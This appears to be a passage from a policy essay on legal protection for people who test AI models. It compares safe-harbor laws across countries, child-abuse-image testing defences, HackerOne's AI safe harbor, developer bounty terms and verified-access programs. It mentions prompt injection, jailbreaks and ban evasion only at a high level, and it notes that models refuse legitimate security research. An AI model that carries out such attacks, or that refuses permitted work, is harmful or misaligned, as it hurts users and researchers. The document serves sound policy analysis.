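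Portugal followed in December 2025 by adding Article 8-A to its cybercrime law. According to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*, Article 7 of Decree-Law 125/2025 made the change. ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026) reports that the decree took effect on April 3, 2026.

The Portuguese conditions are stricter. The exemption covers only acts meant solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security, according to *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025), a summary by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team. Researchers must not seek economic advantage beyond ordinary professional pay or violate personal data protections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. They must immediately report vulnerabilities to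 the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. The law also bans techniques including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering, password theft and malware.

A tester in Lisbon would have to guess whether the ban on social engineering covers prompt injection. The term normally refers to tricking people, and prompt injection tricks a model. A court could reasonably allow the technique because a model is not a person, or decide that lawmakers meant to forbid deceiving an assistant into handing over files.

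The customer with the 12 files would lose protection in both countries for reporting weeks after opening the first file. Nobody would have to decide why the customer waited. But if the honest explanation is true, the law would treat a slow tester like a thief who reported late to get paid.

A 24-hour limit also suits some AI tests poorly, because a tester may need hundreds of trials to measure how often a safeguard fails. The Belgian system partly allows for this, since the first notice can be brief. A tester could send it after first getting past the safeguard, then measure the failure rate on their own accounts. It is less clear when a flaw counts as discovered if an AI agent finds it and the agent's owner reads the results two days later.

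Lawmakers wrote all these rules for security flaws, so Joan's bias study would face much the same legal doubt in Brussels or Lisbon as in Washington.

### Germany has a draft and no law

A German case shows what can happen without such rules. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000. While working on a client's problem, he had found a plain-text password in software made by Modern Solution. He used it to look into a database holding the data of about 700,000 online shoppers, and the flaw was then reported to the company. An appeal court upheld the conviction that November.

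Section 202a of the German criminal code makes it an offence to get around a security measure to reach data that isn't meant for you, with a maximum sentence of three years (KriPoZ, 2024). The federal justice ministry (BMJ, 2024) drafted an amendment that would separate security research from conduct that deserves punishment and lengthen sentences for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure.

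Under the draft, access would be lawful if it was necessary to establish a security flaw and the person intended to find one and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency. The draft did not require the person to actually report the flaw. A prosecutor could use a missing report as evidence that the person never meant to send one, but would still have to argue about what the person intended. In this respect the draft is much closer to the American policy than to the Belgian law.

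The ministry left section 202c, on hacking tools, unchanged. *The new cybercriminal law*, from heise online, explains that the new exemption would also protect preparation for lawful research, but suggests the law should make this clearer.

The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 before parliament could pass the draft. The next coalition promised "legal certainty for IT security research", and the head of the cybersecurity agency has called for protecting researchers from prosecution, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. By August 2026, reform still hadn't happened. Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German association of computer scientists, complained that European rules will require companies to report vulnerabilities while German criminal law stops outsiders from doing so responsibly. Rudl's *Raus aus der Grauzone* (2026) called the reform overdue.

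### Britain's plan for accredited researchers

The UK hasn't changed its rule on unauthorised access either, though ministers have promised to. Two members of the House of Lords, Chris Holmes and Tim Clement-Jones, earlier proposed a broad defence for people who could prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest (CyberUp Campaign, *CyberUp reacts to new amendment tabled to Data (Use and Access) Bill*). The science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected it because it could give criminals a loophole (Computer Weekly, *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*).

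The UK government's plan leans heavily towards official permission. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who meet "certain safeguards". People briefed on the plan described these safeguards to The Record for its May 2026 article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, do the work personally and stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

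An official could check nearly all of this without asking about motive. But only about 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the industry's workforce, hold the accreditation. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that rules tied to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

The plan would do almost nothing for people who test AI models. A jailbreak isn't a scan. A tester who had to stop at the first sign of a flaw also couldn't find out whether it was real or how often the safeguard failed. The proposals don't address AI agents, so it isn't clear whether someone who directs one is doing the work personally.

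Ministers intend to put the reform in a National Security Bill. In July 2026 the bill was still forthcoming, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. A separate National Security (State Threats) Bill had just gone through the Lords. Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* records that members said they hoped to return to unfinished matters in the wider National Security Bill.

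The five countries divide their conditions like this:

| Country | Status | What an outsider can check | What requires a finding about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Prosecutors' policy | How far the person went, and whether a gentler method was available | Whether they acted in the public interest |
| Belgium | In force since 2023, fixed deadlines since 2024 | Reports within 24 and 72 hours, access limited to what was needed, no unapproved publication | No intent to defraud or harm |
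| Portugal | In force since April 2026 | Immediate report, no banned techniques, limits on personal data | Sole aim of finding flaws and improving security, no pursuit of economic advantage |
| Germany | Lapsed draft | Whether the access was necessary | Intention to find a flaw and report it |
| UK | Reported plan | Accreditation, nationality, scanning only, stopping at the first flaw | Nothing reported |

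The necessity conditions still require judgment, since two experts may disagree about whether a second file was needed, though they can use the logs as evidence. Deletion is harder to verify because a company can't confirm that no other copy exists.

### Testing for images of child abuse

Most hacking laws leave some room for an honest purpose. Laws on sexual images of children leave much less, because making or keeping the image is itself the crime. This matters for AI safety because a company can't fully test whether an image model will produce such material without risking that it does.

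US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images. The definition includes computer-generated images that viewers couldn't tell apart from real ones and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate law covers obscene drawings and other depictions. None of these laws has an exception for research or safety testing. A person charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence might protect someone whose model unexpectedly produced one image, but a systematic test could pass the limit in minutes, and the tester would have known what the prompts might produce.

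*Doe v. Boland* (2012) shows that a respectable purpose may not protect someone from liability. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, altered stock photographs of two girls to look like sexual images so he could show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fakes. He avoided prosecution through an agreement with the government in which he admitted breaking the law. The girls' families then sued him, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $300,000. Since preparing evidence for court didn't excuse Boland, running a safety test at a software company probably wouldn't excuse a tester either.

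The law is this strict because an altered photograph can harm the child in it whatever its maker intended, and because collectors could easily use a research exemption as an excuse. But this means American testers have to work indirectly. For example, they can switch off the image generator and check whether the filter refuses written requests, but that doesn't show what the model would draw if the filter failed.

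The UK has chosen to let ministers name the testers. On November 12, 2025, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) announced a "technology testing defence" in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*. The defence covers child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The reason, according to a memorandum from UK Parliament, is that developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked. Ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. These testers could then check models before release, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

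Parliament has since passed the bill, which is now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under section 72, it is an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or other thing made to generate child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

The offence has defences based on purpose. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and there are similar defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A tester could argue that checking a model prevents crime, but they would have to prove it at trial, and few companies would want to rely on that defence.

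The testing defence is meant to remove this risk. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that the Act includes the defence, as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess these generators "for an appropriate purpose". Purpose still matters, but a minister can assess it before the test, while the tester can still change the plan.

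None of this protected anyone when the Act became law, because section 72 was not yet in force. The official text marks all three sections on image generators as prospective, meaning that they haven't started or have no start date. The testing defence also depends on regulations specifying who may test and under what conditions, and developers can't use it until ministers make those regulations and bring them into force.

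Requiring official permission makes more sense here than for ordinary jailbreaks, because few organisations need to do this work, the material is dangerous to store, and hardly anyone would want thousands of hobbyists to try it.

### Ten state bills with no safe harbor

American states have been writing AI laws that affect testers but don't mention them. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, examined ten measures in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had enacted theirs by August 24, 2026, while the two chambers in Massachusetts were still negotiating a bill. None of the ten measures makes researchers liable, and none has a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

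The measures require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. The thresholds are very high. California's, for example, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an ordinary security test falls far below it.

Disclose.io worries that developers will comply with the new laws by restricting their models' capabilities, because they can't know which request might lead to a disaster. A tester who asks a model to help analyse a flaw would then get a refusal, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. AI companies were already refusing these requests before any state acted, and Disclose.io presents the effect of the laws as an inference. The inference is plausible, but no one has measured the effect.

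Michigan's bill has the widest wording, covering a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" whether or not the system's owner agreed to the test. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, or access beyond what was authorized, that impairs a system or its data, so a hired tester falls outside the definition. But developers can still refuse that tester's requests. A true safe harbor could prevent such refusals. Connecticut's definition also doesn't protect uninvited testers, because it depends on permission.

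### What an attacker can do within the rules

An attacker can follow most conduct rules for a while. Someone could use prompt injection to open one file in a stranger's account, stop, notify the company within 24 hours, and sell the technique to a criminal the same afternoon. Until the sale, their record would be identical to a good-faith tester's. If the police caught an intruder three hours after a break-in, the intruder could also claim that the report was nearly ready, and prosecutors would again have to look for evidence of purpose.

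Still, conduct rules limit what an attacker who follows them can gain. Attackers who open only one file, leave the system undisturbed and tell the owner how they got in give up much of the attack's value. The company can also close the hole before many buyers of the exploit use it. This is an advantage over a test of intent, which an attacker can try to pass with a good story after taking everything. The rules work least well against spies and others who need only one file.

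Conduct rules also lead to more mistakes about honest people. Take the 950 testers and 50 attackers from the earlier example, and suppose that 800 of the testers and five of the attackers report on time and meet the other visible conditions. Less than 1% of the people who pass would be attackers, but 150 honest testers would fail, compared with 45 attackers. A country that treats failure as proof of guilt will therefore punish many slow or disorganised people. It would be fairer to guarantee that anyone who meets the conditions won't be prosecuted, and still let those who miss a deadline argue that they acted honestly.

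The British plan would wrongly clear far fewer attackers, but it would also exclude most testers. If the 950 testers held accreditation at the same rate as the UK workforce, about four would qualify. Officials can only approve people they know about, and uninvited testers are often students, hobbyists or people who came across a flaw by accident. Accreditation doesn't guarantee honesty, and neither did Sharp's and Ahmed's senior jobs.

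### Have these laws worked?

There is little direct evidence. According to The Record, British industry groups say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is mildly reassuring about the Belgian and Dutch rules. But Germany fined the programmer in Jülich and hasn't reformed its law, and the US has only a charging policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a legal exemption. The lack of complaints from prosecutors is also weak evidence, since nobody seems to have looked for failed prosecutions.

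A rise in vulnerability reports would not by itself show that Portugal's new law worked. Reports rose 25% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Gesellschaft für Informatik, so a similar rise in Portugal after April might have happened without the law. AI tools that find flaws more quickly could explain the increase, and they could also produce more incorrect reports.

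The Dutch policy has the longest record. The cases of Krol and Gevers suggest that officials can apply its questions sensibly, but two well-known cases can't show how often officials misapply them. Neither Belgium nor Portugal appears to have published how many suspects have claimed the exemption or how many of those claims failed.

Belgium is well placed to answer this question. Researchers there must notify the national agency to get protection, so the agency already has a dated record of who came forward. Matching those records with police complaints would show how many researchers still faced an investigation and how many reported only after the system's owner had caught them.

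## Can AI companies settle the matter by giving permission?

A company that runs a model can protect testers without waiting for legislators or prosecutors. If it gives permission before the test, the access is authorized, and a tester who stays within the permission doesn't need to prove a good motive.

How much a company's permission helps depends on its wording. If the company publishes a statement that it considers the research authorized, a prosecutor will struggle to prove unauthorized access under the CFAA. If it promises only not to sue, that promise doesn't bind prosecutors, and the tester has to argue that an invitation to look for flaws implied permission. In *Sullivan*, the Ninth Circuit rejected permission given after the fact but left open whether a bug bounty gives permission in advance. An explicit authorization issued before the testing should count as permission.

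Some companies seem to promise more than they can deliver. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, promises in its bounty rules not to pursue "civil or criminal action" over good-faith violations or report them to the police. Only governments bring criminal charges, so in criminal cases the useful part is the promise not to notify the police.

A company also can't waive other laws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that knowingly getting a model to generate certain content, particularly images or video, is illegal in some places, even for a test.

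A company also cannot give permission for anyone else's computers. An AI assistant may run on one company's servers, use another company's model and read email stored by a third. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems run by its contractors, even those under an Anthropic web address. A tester could have the model maker's written consent and still face a complaint from the email provider, much as the Iowa testers had the state's permission but not the county's.

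Most companies limit their promises to good-faith research, so whether a promise applies can still depend on a person's purpose. If a thief broke in and claimed that such a promise covered the break-in, the company would reply that it never gave thieves permission, and a court might have to decide what the person intended. The court could avoid that question if the company had also banned specific conduct, such as downloading customers' data, and the thief had done it.

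### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies to make two commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research followed the company's disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 of the copyright law and waive any terms of use that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

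Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed someone's data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. The protection would cover research into any behavior the company's usage policy forbids, so Joan could study bias as well as poison instructions.

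Longpre and colleagues argued that this wouldn't help attackers, because people could claim protection only if a later review found that they had followed the rules. Reviewing conduct afterward works for lawsuits, since a court can look at the whole record, but it works less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide while the test is still going on.

They suggested two ways to handle this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through the access keys they hand out. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to share control could instead publish the criteria and outcomes of appeals, and ideally involve independent reviewers.

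### Suspended accounts

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Its main example is the artist Reid Southen, whose work on copyrighted images came up in the Copyright Office's inquiry. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspended researchers soon lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and they struggle to open new accounts because the company also blocks their credit cards and email addresses.

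Midjourney's terms warned people that if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". But the suspensions were what interrupted Southen's work, so a promise not to sue would not have helped him much.

Southen is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly his own account. The authors withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers' identities and didn't give a total. They also acknowledged that their informal discussions left out people who had been too worried to start testing.

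They reviewed the policies of seven companies, the four above plus Google, Meta and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reasons for enforcement, and they found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies had safe harbors for ordinary security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI added some model safety research to its safe harbor after reading a draft of the paper.

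More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks and that Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its service, though without an explicit legal promise. They still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection, and they wanted lawmakers to require safe harbors if companies wouldn't adopt them.

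### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

In 2024, HackerOne asked the Justice Department to cover AI research in its charging policy. In January 2026, HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that companies on its platform could adopt. The statement defines good-faith AI research as testing or correcting "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Its conditions on avoiding harm and using the findings are much the same as the Justice Department's.

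HackerOne's definition is broader than the Department's in two ways. It covers "unintended outcomes", and bias easily counts as one even if it isn't a security flaw. It also drops the word "solely", so a researcher with mixed motives has less to fear. But the findings must still help the AI system or its users, so Joan would have the same difficulty with job applicants who never used the chatbot.

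Companies that adopt the statement promise to:

- treat the research as authorized
- lift terms of service that would interfere with it, on a limited basis
- not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical safeguards
- confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else takes legal action, when the researcher asks and the company has the information

The promises cover only systems the company owns or controls, and only research that people report to it while its program is active. Researchers may lose protection if they withhold findings until someone pays, take sensitive data, or copy a model to build a competing product. The statement includes no promise to keep accounts open, so it provides most of Longpre's legal safe harbor but little of the technical one.

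In its guidance to companies, HackerOne adds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. HackerOne doesn't name anyone to make the final decision, so a serious dispute could still end up in court. It also tells companies not to withdraw protection retroactively.

It is hard to find out who has adopted the statement, because HackerOne does not appear to have published a list. Its announcement (HackerOne, 2026) names Anthropic, General Motors and others as customers, but customers haven't necessarily adopted the statement. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, the field for the AI safe harbor is empty. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't adopted the statement, because the field for HackerOne's older security safe harbor is empty too.

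pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older safe harbor, introduced in 2022, at 171 of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account, or 29%. pwnkit makes an AI tool for finding security flaws and hasn't published its underlying data, so nobody else can easily check the count. Adoption of the AI version could be slower, because companies have to choose it, whereas HackerOne turns on the older one by default for new programs.

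pwnkit also found that 131 programs banned automated testing and only two explicitly allowed it, while most of the others urged caution or didn't mention it. Even a tester with a safe harbor could therefore break a company's rules by using an AI agent to do the work.

### What developers' own terms cover

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks and harmful answers are out of scope, though Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them. According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic runs a separate bounty for weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers.

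Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith, but doesn't explicitly call their research authorized. It presumes good faith if researchers meet a list of conditions, but keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to that clause two years earlier.

OpenAI's terms go further in some respects. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that might not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private information, as long as the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading account bans, so researchers can legitimately report on conduct that would normally look suspicious. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds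 of jailbreak, such as those involving biological risks.

The bounty follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions, according to SecurityWeek. Klyman and colleagues reported that the safe harbor in those rules covered "academic research related to model safety" in limited cases. Joan might therefore have legal protection for jailbreaks that OpenAI wouldn't pay for. A hobbyist doing the same work would have a weaker claim, because the wording refers to academic research.

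IBM, which also develops AI models, uses a definition of good faith close to the Justice Department's, covering only research done "solely" on security flaws (IBM, 2025). IBM also added itself to those whom researchers must avoid harming. A tester whose honest findings might embarrass IBM could reasonably ask whether embarrassment counts as harm.

If the company had adopted rules like these, they would settle the case of the customer who opened 12 strangers' files. Anthropic forbids attacking other people's accounts and downloading their data, and the customer did both. With similar rules, the company could withhold protection without deciding whether the customer was a thief. To earn OpenAI's reward, the customer would also have to make the injection work at least half the time.

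### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic also check the identity of people who want to use their models for security work, and then block fewer of their requests. This mainly helps people who use a model to test other systems, such as the Hugging Face staff whom commercial models refused to help after the break-in. Approved users still need the owner's permission to enter someone else's computers.

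OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak Access. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. They also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

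People with Blue access get fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol. They need Red access to get fewer refusals from the Astra models, and organizations need further approval to use the specialized GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI can still block requests that look too risky or ambiguous.

Since October 2026, Anthropic has had three tiers, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | What Anthropic asks for |
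|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, secure logins |
| Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of security work, staff background checks, stricter account security |
| Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a review carried out with the US government |

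A testing firm applying for the Red Team tier can show a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks.

The program changes only Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Joan could pass every check and still get the same refusals to her questions about poison.

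### Identity in place of purpose

Both programs require applicants to describe their work, so the companies ask about purpose. But they can check a passport or a certificate much more easily than a person's plans. Anthropic also bans any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule only catches attackers who disclose their intent.

After approval, the companies rely mainly on monitoring. Anthropic normally requires users to let it retain data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. Under its contract for organizations, OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, ask for more documents or take legal action. Customers who give false information break the contract, and they must cover OpenAI's costs if their misuse leads to claims by others.

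Verification can still deter misuse, since investigators would know whose account to look at. Verified status may also help an honest tester show a prosecutor that they had nothing to hide. But it is weak evidence of good faith, because people with good credentials can commit crimes. Ahmed was a senior security engineer when he stole from two cryptocurrency exchanges, and an employer's background check might have found nothing. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate could have cited bounties from two companies as credentials.

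### Can companies choose their critics?

A company that decides who may test its model has a reason to prefer friendly testers. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs. OpenAI also selects and commissions its own network of outside red teamers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

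Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws, but it also asks them not to disclose anything until it has confirmed in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for confirming, so a slow reply could delay an embarrassing result indefinitely.

Companies can fairly reply that they need to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it, and that publishing every detail of their checks would help attackers pass them. These are good reasons for a limited delay and some secrecy, but not for making the company the final judge of a researcher's good faith. An outside reviewer could see the confidential evidence without publishing it, and a delay of up to 90 days would give the company time to fix the flaw.

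### Independent testers and false identities

Individuals, however skilled, can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. Small firms can apply for the Red Team tier, but those without a recognized accreditation or similar proof need at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, and its program isn't available in every region.

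The lowest tier covers bug bounty hunters and people who maintain free software, and Anthropic aims to decide their applications within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reported that Anthropic blocked its writer's work one morning and approved the writer within three hours. The writer suspected that having public work tied to an organization had helped. This is one person's experience from before the current tiers. If the guess is right, though, beginners may wait longer or be rejected.

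Anthropic has some reason to be stricter in the higher tiers, because a working exploit can do more damage than an analysis of old malware. It could still let experienced individuals qualify with a public record of accepted reports, which is much of what it asks of firms.

Verification also requires testers to give their legal names to a company that might later sue them. A firm promise not to sue would make it easier to ask testers for identification, so safe harbors and verified access work better together.

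Attackers can avoid the checks by taking over an approved account, much as the Storm-2139 group allegedly used other customers' keys. The required security settings make this harder. OpenAI requires a hardware key whose credentials can't be copied to another device, and from December 15, 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys even in its lowest tier. These measures don't stop someone who uses their real name but lies about their plans. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

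### No figures on refusals or mistakes

Neither company appears to have published how many people applied for verified access, how many it refused, or how many approved users misused their access. Anthropic reports only that Red Team reviews are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

In its help pages, OpenAI apologizes for a technical error in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Blue users. It doesn't say how many people this affected, or whether the error had let in people who didn't qualify. Users who lost access can reapply, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee they will get it back. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

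Figures on wrongful bans are just as scarce. Companies could publish how many researchers appealed a suspension and how many got their accounts back. If a company restored 40 of 100 accounts after appeals, its first decisions would be unreliable. If it restored only two, its decisions might be accurate or its appeals process might be a formality. An outside reviewer would need to examine a sample of the other 98 to find out which.
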